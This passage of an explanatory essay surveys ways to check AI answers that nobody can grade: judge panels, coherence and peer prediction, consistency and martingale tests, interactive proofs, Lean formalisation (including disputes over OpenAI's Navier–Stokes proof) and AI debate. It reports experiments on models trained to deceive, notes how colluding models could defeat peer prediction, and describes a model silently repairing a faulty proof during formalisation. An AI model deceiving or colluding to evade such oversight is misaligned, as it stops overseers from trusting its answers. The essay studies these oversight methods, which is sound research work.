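| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
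| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest judges' errors overlapped most, even though the judges came from three different companies. Adding weaker models made the errors more independent, but the larger panel was less accurate than the best three alone. Anyone choosing a panel for its diversity therefore has to check against labels that the diversity doesn't come mainly from extra mistakes.

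But errors in the answer key could explain much of this pattern. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and strong judges each make independent mistakes on 4% of the questions. Every judge that answers a mislabelled question correctly is marked wrong. Each judge then appears to be wrong on about 8% of the questions, and the correlation between their apparent errors is about 0.46, although their real errors are independent. The correlation between a strong judge and one that is right only about two thirds of the time would be about 0.1, close to the 0.07 that Hossain and colleagues measured between the leading models and the small ones. They showed that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random hardly changes the correlation for a panel of weak judges. But a few wrong labels matter far more when judges are seldom wrong. Experts would have to recheck the questions that the strong judges missed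 together to find out how much of the overlap is real.

Even moderate overlap can make a comparison look more certain than it is. If ten judges compare two systems on 100 questions, they cast 1,000 votes on only 100 questions. Hossain and colleagues drew many such samples and tested each for a significant difference. In one category, 79% of samples showed a significant difference when every vote counted as a separate observation, compared with 52% when each question counted as one observation. In mathematics, the choice made almost no difference.

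### Coherence and truth in epistemology

Agreement is a simple case of coherence, which is how well a set of claims fits together. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that if several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, the story can become very likely, even if nobody would believe any of the witnesses alone. Defenders of coherence hoped to generalise this into a rule that the more coherent of two sets of claims is the more probable, other things being equal.

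Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that no measure of coherence can satisfy this rule, even with independent witnesses. Take three claims, each reported by a different witness, and let x be the chance that a witness would report a claim if it were false, divided by the chance of reporting it if it were true. A perfect witness has an x of 0, and one whose reports have nothing to do with the truth has an x of 1. Before the reports, let a₀ be the probability that all three claims are true, a₁ the probability that exactly one is false, and so on. After the reports,

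probability that all three are true = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

Here are two possible stories about an outbreak, each with a 10% chance of being entirely true before anyone reports anything:

| | All true | One false | Two false | All false | Probability with good witnesses (x = 0.1) | Probability with weaker witnesses (x = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 10% | 30% | 0% | 60% | 77% | 31% |
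| Story B | 10% | 20% | 60% | 10% | 79% | 28% |

Good witnesses are unlikely to make two mistakes, so the main danger is that a single claim is false, and story A is more exposed to that. Weaker witnesses could easily make two mistakes, which is a greater danger to story B. A story's coherence depends on how its claims relate to each other, so it stays the same whoever reports them. If a measure ranks A as more coherent, good witnesses provide a counterexample; if it ranks B as more coherent, weaker ones do; and if it ranks them equally, both do.

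The formula also shows that Lewis was right when x is below 1, since even poor witnesses then raise the probability of what they report. When x is 1, the probability of either story stays at 10%. Agreement can multiply the evidence each report provides, but it can't create evidence when the reports provide none. Erik Olsson reached a similar impossibility result in *Against Coherence* (2005) for witnesses who may be fully reliable or guessing, when nobody knows which.

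Defenders of coherence have retreated to weaker claims. Bovens and Hartmann proposed a partial ranking, which counts one set as more coherent only if it is at least as probable however reliable the witnesses are, and leaves pairs like A and B unranked. Staffan Angere argued in 2007 that a measure with exceptions may still be a useful rule of thumb when little else is known. Franz Dietrich and Luca Moretti (2005) looked at confirmation instead of probability and proved that evidence for one claim also supports other claims that cohere with it strongly enough. This is probably the most useful reply for people who test AI systems, because it doesn't require coherence alone to establish the truth. If a laboratory confirms one claim in a tightly connected diagnosis, the others become more credible too, but someone still has to obtain that confirmation.

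### Choosing the labels that fit together

Some recent methods use coherence to train models. Consistency alone was too weak a requirement for contrast-consistent search, since many irrelevant patterns satisfied it. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a much stronger requirement, mutual predictability. They asked a base model to label a large set of claims as true or false. The quality of a set of labels is

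score = α × Σ log P(this label, given all the others) − number of contradictions

where α sets how much predictability counts. If the labels mark correct solutions to school maths problems as true and incorrect ones as false, the model can pick up the pattern and predict each label from the rest. Random labels have no pattern, so they score badly.

The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labels, and repairs contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both marked true. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if it falls, to avoid getting stuck. Wen and colleagues then trained the model on the resulting labels.

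On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the model reached 90.9%, compared with 92.0% after training on the answer key and 63.0% for contrast-consistent search. On school maths, the corresponding figures were 77.0%, 78.1% and 67.0%. The researchers suspected a mistake because the results were so good, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code and a different model.

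The method removes labels that don't fit the rest, including bad ones it started with. The check for contradictions is mainly there to prevent a trivial solution, in which every claim gets the same label and all the labels are therefore easy to predict. Without the check, the search almost always ended this way on one task.

As with semantic entropy, a falsehood that all of a model's textbooks share would pass. Claims such as "an airborne toxin causes the disease", "masks prevent it" and "clean water makes no difference" predict one another very well. The TruthfulQA result is somewhat reassuring, because labels that followed popular opinion would have done badly. But TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, and people have written a great deal to correct the misconceptions in it, so the model may have learned the corrections. Wen and colleagues couldn't inspect the model's training text to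 find out.

The method also can't find a pattern that the model hasn't already learned. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method's labels were no more accurate than random guesses. That definition was arbitrary, but a true theory that nobody has thought of might be just as hard for the method to find.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such training can work. Many rules fit a limited set of labels, and a large model can easily learn one that fails on new cases. Preferring behaviour that is jointly likely under the original model amounts to preferring the rule with the shortest description in that model's terms. The paper calls the training process as a whole semi-supervised, because it still uses labels and extends them by coherence. How well this works depends on how closely the original model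 matches the process that generates the right answers, and the match is poor for a disease that every textbook gets wrong.

### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction is a family of methods that economists developed to get honest reports from people when nobody can check them. It doesn't reward agreement directly. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models and illustrates the idea with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many turns does it make? The obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the radii, but the correct one is 4, because going round the large circle adds a turn. Someone who knows that the answer is 4 can usually guess that most other people will say 3, while people who say 3 don't expect anyone to say 4. An onlooker who can't do the mathematics could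 therefore tell who knows more from how well people predict each other's answers.

Rewarding people for predicting others well and being hard to predict themselves would be a mistake, Qiu and colleagues note, because they could predict honestly and answer at random. The researchers therefore gave the job of predicting to a separate model, the expert:

1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question.
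2. The expert estimates how likely one participant's answer is, before and after reading another participant's answer.
3. The participant whose answer the expert read earns log P(after) − log P(before).
4. The process repeats for every pair of participants, and the expert earns a reward for giving accurate probabilities.

If reading an answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 50%, its author scores ln(0.5 / 0.2), or about 0.92. An irrelevant answer scores zero, and a misleading one gets a negative score.

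A classical theorem assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the participants' answers are related. Under that assumption, no participant can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest, and no other stable arrangement gives anyone a higher reward. Shared beliefs are unrealistic, so Qiu and colleagues proved a second theorem that instead assumes a large pool of participants and experts whose starting beliefs come from the same population and don't differ too much. Someone who lies while everyone else is honest can then gain only a little.

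In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to give deceptive answers, then trained it again with rewards from peer prediction. It recovered most of its lost accuracy, although the model producing those rewards had only 135 million parameters, about one sixtieth as many as Llama. An ordinary judge model with 7 billion parameters helped less. In other tests, judge models did worse than chance at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the difference in size was more than 100-fold.

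The method is therefore good at catching lone liars and empty answers. But the theorems concern honesty, and an honest participant may be wrong. If every model has learned that a toxin causes the disease, "it's the toxin" predicts the others' answers and gets a good score. The only participant who knows about the laboratory culture may gain nothing by reporting it, because it doesn't help predict what the others will say. Qiu and colleagues suggest making the group larger and more diverse, so that nobody can be sure of being the only one who knows something, but they consider this a heuristic, not a robust solution.

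The theorems don't cover collusion. The mirror image from the three-judge example returns if all the participants swap yes and no and the expert expects them to. Each answer is then exactly as useful for predicting the others as before, so lying together is rewarded as much as honesty.

### Consistent forecasts

No one can check a forecast against the outcome when it is made, but related forecasts can already contradict each other. Suppose a system gives a 60% chance that an outbreak will end by June and a 50% chance that it will end by September. These can't both be sensible, because an outbreak that ends by June has also ended by September. A trader could sell the system a bet that pays $1 if the outbreak ends by June, for 60 cents, and buy from it a bet that pays $1 if the outbreak ends by September, for 50 cents. Whenever the first bet pays out, so does the second, so the trader always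 makes at least 10 cents.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2024) proposes checks of this kind for systems that nobody can grade. Paleka and other colleagues then measured a forecaster's inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it, and found that more consistent language models tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Feng, Wang and colleagues found a similar relationship for judge models in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). They counted how often 13 judges changed their preference when two answers swapped places, and how often a judge preferred one answer to a second and the second to a third, but not the first to the third. Judges with fewer of these inconsistencies did better on labelled tests, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.89.

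These correlations may arise because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. If so, training a model only to be consistent wouldn't necessarily make it more accurate. A judge that always prefers the longer answer passes both of Feng and colleagues' checks perfectly. Similarly, a forecaster that works out every probability from one false theory of the disease will never contradict itself, and a trader could profit from it only by knowing something about the outbreak. A failed check does show that something is wrong. At least one of the June and September forecasts has to change, though the contradiction alone doesn't show which.

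### Predictable changes of mind

Beliefs can also be inconsistent over time. If a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely but expects to think it 80% likely after reading tomorrow's report, it should raise its forecast now. A Bayesian's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities it could hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. It shouldn't be possible to predict from the forecaster's present belief which way new evidence will move the forecast.

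*Martingale Score* (He and Shirado, 2025) turns this into a test that needs no labels. A model gives a probability for each of many claims, reasons about them, and gives new probabilities. A regression then measures how well the starting probability predicts the change. For example, suppose the claims that start at 70% end up at 80% on average, and those that start at 30% end up at 20%. The slope is (0.1 − (−0.1)) / (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.5, but it should be near zero. Reasoning seems to have made this model more confident in whatever it already believed, a fault called belief entrenchment. He and Shirado found more of it in some models, such as GPT-4o, with some ways of prompting a model to reason, and on some subjects, including forecasting. Where labels existed, the score also predicted accuracy.

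The score comes closer than the other methods to measuring truth-seeking, because it is based on how a model revises its beliefs. But a model that never changes its mind has a slope of exactly zero, however wrong it is. The inquirer described earlier, who stayed certain that a coin was fair through a million 0s, would also have a slope of zero.

The test can also give a false alarm, because the martingale property applies to the average change that the model itself expects in its forecasts, while a regression uses the changes that actually happened. Suppose a model is too cautious at first, and gives a 70% chance to claims of which 80% are true and a 30% chance to claims of which 20% are true. If it then reads good evidence and corrects itself, its average forecasts move from 70% to 80% and from 30% to 20%, exactly like those of the entrenched model. Someone has to check how many of the claims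 were true to find out which model has learned something.

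## When can an answer be proved correct?

For some questions, an answer can come with a certificate, which is extra material that lets anyone confirm the answer without labels and without trusting whoever gave it. For example, a system that claims 8,633 is not prime can give the factors 89 and 97, which a checker can multiply. The result of the check doesn't depend on the system's track record, its confidence, or whether it wants to deceive.

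Some checks need no certificate, only a few coin tosses. A matrix is a table of numbers. To multiply matrix A by matrix B, one takes each row of A with each column of B, multiplies the entries in matching positions and adds the results. If both tables have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, this ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper way to check a claimed product C:

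1. Make a list r of 0s and 1s by tossing a coin for each entry.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. This gives A(Br), which equals (AB)r, without anyone having to work out AB.
3. Multiply C by r, and reject C if the answer differs from A(Br).

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a system claims that the last entry is 51. There are four possible lists r:

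| r | A(Br) | Cr | Does the wrong product pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Yes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Yes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | No |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | No |

The wrong product passes half the time, and no wrong product of any size passes more often. Suppose C has an error in column j, and fix every entry of r except the j-th. In the row with the error, changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes the difference between A(Br) and Cr by the size of the error. The difference can't be zero for both values, so at least one of them reveals the error.

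After twenty rounds with fresh coin tosses, a wrong product has at most a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of passing, which is less than one in a million. For matrices of size 1,000, twenty rounds take about 60 million steps, or 6% of the work of multiplying, and for size 10,000 they take 0.6%.

The probability comes entirely from the checker's coin tosses. It doesn't matter which matrices people ask about or how the system made its mistake, as long as the system can't predict the tosses. (If it knew that r would be (1, 0), it could put an error in the second column and the check would miss it.) A wrong product has a one-in-a-million chance of passing. The chance that a product that passed is wrong also depends on how often the system makes mistakes. But even if 99 in every 100 of its products are wrong, only about one in 10,000 of those that pass will be.

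### Questioning whoever gave the answer

In the late 1980s, the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of program checkers, which may also test an answer by running the program that gave it on further inputs. Suppose a program compares two railway maps and reports that they show different networks, meaning that no renaming of the stations would turn one map into the other. The checker secretly picks one of the maps by coin toss, replaces its station names with random numbers, and runs the program again to see whether it reports that the result shows the same network as the first map. The checker does this twenty times.

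If the networks are different, a correct program can always identify which map the checker used. If they are the same, the renumbered map looks the same whichever way the coin landed, so the program can only guess. Its chance of guessing right twenty times is again less than one in a million.

The program has no access to the result of the coin toss, so a program that has given a wrong answer is very likely to fail. This makes the test different from Roxanne checking her petrol gauge against itself. Passing confirms only this answer about these two maps, and the program may be wrong about other maps. Failing shows that the program has a fault somewhere, though its original answer might still be right.

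Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power, who may lie and change tactics, answers questions from a verifier with limited time. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) sets out the two requirements. Completeness means the prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, and soundness means the prover can't convince the verifier of a false one. Most protocols allow a tiny chance of error, as Freivalds' test does.

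A surprising number of questions have such proofs. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, cites Adi Shamir's 1992 proof that they cover every yes/no question a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation took longer than the age of the universe. An example is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. With two provers who can't communicate, the verifier can check them against each other, like a detective questioning suspects separately. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) explains that a fast verifier can then confirm the results of even longer calculations. (Debate between AI systems before a judge extends the same idea.)

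The honest prover in Shamir's theorem, though, may have to do more work than any real machine can. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes basing AI safety on "doubly-efficient" interactive proofs, in which the honest prover's work is feasible as well as the verifier's.

### What soundness guarantees

Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum applied this theory to machine learning in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). They train a model to prove its answers to a fixed verifier, using greatest common divisors as an example. Such a model might answer 53 for 212 and 159, and add the equation 212 − 159 = 53. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. If the model had answered 1, it could not have supplied a valid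 equation, because adding or subtracting multiples of 212 and 159 always gives a multiple of 53.

Soundness is a statement about the verifier:

for every question, every wrong answer and every prover, the chance that the verifier accepts is at most s

where s is a small number such as one in a million. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a self-proving model's success at convincing the verifier is, by contrast, an average over some collection of questions. Training can raise or lower that average, but it can't affect soundness.

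Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 980 right and supplies valid proofs for 900. Leaving aside the tiny chance of error, those 900 answers are all right. The other 100 are the 20 mistakes and 80 right answers that the model could not prove. The 98% average alone would not show where the mistakes are. If the next 1,000 questions are much harder, the model may prove only 300 of its answers, but those 300 will still be right. Probes and judge models, by contrast, need checking against new labels for each new kind of question.

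An answer can be proved correct this way only if someone already knows how to check that type of answer. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that self-proving models rely on hand-designed verifiers, and it studies verifiers that are trained models. A trained verifier could cover more kinds of question, but people would have to rely on tests to find out how often it accepts wrong answers.

### What Lean checks

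In mathematics, a single verifier can handle a huge range of questions. Lean, a proof assistant, checks proofs written in its own formal language. Its small core program, the kernel, confirms that each step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. A persuasive explanation can't make up for a missing step. However, authors can use the keyword "sorry" to leave a gap for later, so anyone relying on a finished proof needs to check that it contains no such gaps and adds no axioms.

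People still have to trust the kernel and the axioms. Programmers have found bugs in the kernels of proof assistants, so a second, separately written checker is a sensible precaution for an important proof. But problems are most likely to come from the formal statement of the theorem, because Lean can't check whether it means what its author intended.

Fermat's Last Theorem is that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so someone who states the theorem for natural numbers and forgets to exclude 0 has written a false statement, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A machine could instantly refute that statement with a valid proof, but it would not have refuted Fermat's Last Theorem.

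In late 2025 Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for problem 124 on a well-known list of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. The proof was valid, but the statement it proved lacked a restriction from an earlier paper by Erdős and his colleagues. The version with the restriction is much harder.

When a system attempts many problems, formal statements that are easy because of a mistake make up a larger share of what it proves than of what it attempts. Suppose 20 of 1,000 statements contain such a mistake, and a system proves all 20 and 5% of the rest. It then has 69 valid proofs, and 20 of them, or 29%, prove the wrong theorem, although only 2% of the statements were faulty. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a benchmark that faces this risk. Of its 68 problems, 50 came from an existing collection of formal conjectures,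 and an AI system wrote the formal statements of the other 18. Epoch AI's staff reviewed these 18 but warn that they are not Lean experts and that there may be errors.

Even when a theorem is stated correctly in Lean, the Lean proof may not match the original argument. AI systems often write a proof in ordinary language and then translate it into Lean, a process called autoformalisation, and the translation can change the argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and declared both factors non-negative. The factorisation is wrong, and x − 1 is negative when x is 0. When asked to translate this proof into Lean, the model found the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. The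 Lean check therefore confirmed that the theorem is true, but not that the original argument was valid.

A system that keeps revising its Lean code until the kernel accepts it will replace a faulty argument with a sound one if it can, and nothing in the procedure discourages this. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate all mathematical writing faithfully. One reason is that whether a phrase refers to anything can be an unsolved problem. For example, "the smallest even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes" refers to nothing if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Like the worst-case results in earlier sections, this doesn't stop an expert from comparing one paper with its Lean version, though that is slow work.

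### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can ever break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 8 September 2026) claims that it can. In its solution, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth external force acts on it, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time while its energy stays finite. The official problem has four versions, and OpenAI claims to have settled the two that allow such a force. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the argument 88 hours after the first agents started work, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours producing and checking a Lean version.

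A formal check can show that a theorem is true without helping anyone see why. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. But the written proof is 166 pages long, and the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said in Science News's *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think anyone had completely verified it, "certainly not on the human side". Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it.

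In October, Bastounis and colleagues showed that the Lean code and the paper contain different proofs. One estimate in the paper bounds the derivatives (rates of change) of a function using derivatives four orders higher. The closest result in the Lean code needs five orders, so it is weaker than the paper's claim. A later bound on the fluid's pressure also differs, and the Lean code proves it in another way. These differences don't show that the paper is wrong, but they mean that the Lean check doesn't confirm its proof, so referees will have to examine it as they would any other paper.

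The theorem is much better supported than the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Anyone who doubts the theorem now would have to doubt the formal statement, the axioms or the kernel. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explains that the Clay Institute requires publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance before it considers an award, so the earliest it could do so is late 2028. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

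### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published a much larger collection from the same unreleased model, with the announcement *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The collection contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, in fields from number theory to mathematical physics. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. If each group has one main result, that makes about 156 with a formal proof and 216 without.

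Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. Such an error is easy to miss in a long written proof, but the kernel would have rejected it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* lists faults in their proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

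These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the collection, but the collection's error rate is unknown because experts had hardly begun to read the rest. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* noted in October that mathematicians had not confirmed the claims about famous problems and major results usually take months or years to review. The advisory group OpenAI had consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings either.

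By late November opinions still varied widely. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs contained errors, possibly serious ones, and worried mainly about those without a Lean version. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. Michael Douglas of Harvard saw the beginning of a new era for mathematics.

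Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. The number of failures doesn't affect whether a correctly stated theorem with a Lean proof is true, but it matters a good deal for an unformalised proof. A model that tries 4,000 problems has 4,000 chances to produce a convincing but faulty argument, and whoever selects the results for publication may not notice the error. To judge the proofs that nobody has checked, readers need to know how often the model presented a proof as correct and how often such a proof was correct.

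A Lean proof also doesn't show whether a result is new or who deserves credit for it. In August, OpenAI released ten results by GPT-6 Astra as *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

A proof can certify an answer only to people who can read it. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework from particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense, which is part of another Millennium Prize Problem. Hindustan Times reports that the proof runs to 1,147 pages and that OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, so for now everyone else has to rely on OpenAI's word.

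### What Gödel and Tarski rule out

Two theorems from the 1930s limit what formal proof can achieve. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency if it can express basic arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms. Lean's logic is such a system, so if it is consistent, nobody can use it to prove that. A successful proof would show that the logic is inconsistent, since an inconsistent system can prove any statement, including that it is consistent.

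Mathematicians can prove Lean's logic consistent from stronger assumptions. Mario Carneiro did this in 2019 for an earlier version of Lean, assuming the consistency of standard set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. But then the consistency of that set theory is still unproved. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) describes this regress, in which every verifier needs another to check it. A verifier can't end the regress by checking itself, just as Roxanne couldn't test her gauge against itself. In practice, people stop at a verifier they accept without further proof, as they accept an axiom. They have good reasons to accept Lean's kernel, since it is small and many people have examined it, but those reasons don't prove it correct.

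Alfred Tarski showed that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If a program could always tell true sentences from false ones, its behaviour could be expressed as such a formula, so no program can. Any AI system, however powerful, will therefore answer some arithmetical questions wrongly or not at all.

Neither theorem prevents anyone from checking a given proof. A formal proof is a finite list of lines, and the checker only has to confirm that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. A simple program can do this for any proof that fits in its memory. Tarski's theorem rules out the far harder task of deciding whether an arbitrary sentence is true. Gödel's theorem leaves a doubt about the axioms, but that doubt applies equally to every proof in the system, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

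### Claims about the world

Certificates work when the question itself determines the right answer, as it does when a system is asked for the factors of 8,633. Whether the town's well contains the bacterium depends on the water. If a system claims that the bacterium is there and supplies text as a certificate, then by the two-worlds argument, a verifier that reads only the system's text can't be both complete and sound, whatever questions it asks.

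Parts of an empirical argument can still have certificates. Anyone can check the percentages in the outbreak report. A digital signature can show that the report came from someone with the laboratory's secret key, but not that the laboratory tested the right sample. Ordinary software tests don't cover every possible input, and the tests themselves may be faulty. A proof that software meets its specification does cover every input, but someone has to judge whether the specification describes what the users need.

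Even the Navier–Stokes result has this limitation. According to the theorem, the equations allow a fluid's speed to grow without limit. A real fluid can't move infinitely fast, so OpenAI interprets the result as a breakdown in how the equations model the fluid, not as a prediction about water. Engineers use the same equations to design aircraft and study blood flow, and they know where to trust them because people have compared them with measurements of real fluids.

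## Can a weaker judge find the truth by making systems argue?

Suppose one AI system tells a town council that a well caused an outbreak, and a second system blames the food stall beside it. Nobody on the council can assess either report, so the council has the systems argue. The first system points out that 90 of the 120 patients drank from the well. The second replies that the well can't be the cause, because the first patients fell ill in April and the well didn't open until 12 May. The first system answers that the well opened on 28 March, and quotes the sentence in the council's minutes that records the opening. A clerk can look up that sentence without knowing any epidemiology.

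If the minutes give 28 March, the objection fails. The second system had a strong incentive to attack its opponent's weakest step, so its failed objection is also some evidence that the steps it didn't attack are correct.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other. Two systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the one that gave the most useful true information, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Neither system has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. Refuting a single point is enough to win, so a debate follows one path through all the possible arguments. The paper compares this to Go, where a novice can't tell whether a master's move is good but can watch two equally strong players continue from it and count the final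 score.

A debate has to end at something the judge can trust. As Irving and colleagues note, debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. A dispute about whether the laboratory tested the well water must therefore end with a check with the laboratory or of its records.

### What perfect debaters could establish

Suppose a debater, Alice, says that there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million. The correct number is 78,498, because she mistakenly counted 8,633 as a prime. The judge has no time to check a million numbers, so Alice must also state how many primes are in each half of the range. Her two figures add up to her incorrect total, so at least one of them is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, only 8,633 is left, and Bob gives its factors, 89 and 97. The judge has needed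 only a few additions and one multiplication to confirm that Alice is wrong.

Irving and colleagues use prime counting to illustrate a theorem. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory. An interactive proof with one prover can settle the same questions, but in a debate the opponent does the questioning instead of the judge.

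The theorem assumes perfect players, who never miss a winning reply. Because real debaters make mistakes and real judges have prejudices, the proposal also depends on the unproven assumption that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true is an empirical question, and that the answer may differ from one setting to another. They worried that people might keep believing what they already believed, and that a dispute about a very long proof might come down to concepts unfamiliar to the judge.

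### Debates about a text the judge can't see

"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels, six in all. From six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest program won on 88.9% of the pictures if its opponent had to name a digit in advance, and on 74.4% if its opponent did not have to.

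Later experiments replaced the picture with a long story from QuALITY, a reading test, and let the debaters quote from the story. The first of these experiments used human debaters and only one or two turns, and often failed to help judges, according to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026). Results improved with stronger debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), language models argued about stories hidden from the judge. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further.

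Some of this benefit comes from debaters quoting decisive sentences that the judge hasn't read, and the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the story too. A system that understands a disease better than any doctor may have no such sentence to quote, because its advantage is in how it reasons about facts that everyone can see.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks of this second kind, including mathematics, coding and logic. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer while the judge asks questions. Debate did better on every task when they assigned the consultant a right or wrong answer at random. Consultancy is a weak baseline in that setup, because half the time the only speaker argues for a wrong answer. A judge answering alone is a stronger baseline, and debate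 didn't consistently beat it on tasks without a hidden text.

### Debaters who only know more than the judge

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. Claude Opus 4.5 debated a copy of itself about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read three short turns from each side, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead questioned a lone consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

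The first result may be partly luck. The number of right answers rose from 38 to 53 out of 92, and 92 people tossing coins would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The group also started below chance, so part of the rise may only reflect an unlucky start. But a second set of participants, who read debates before discussing them in groups, improved from 52% to 63%. Across both sets, about 61% of readers were right after a debate, which is very unlikely to be luck. The quarter or so who rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time. Debate does seem to help people, though they still chose the false statement about four times in ten.

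Debate had no consistent effect on the accuracy of model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that could be chance, and the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief about the topic, it chose the true statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards.

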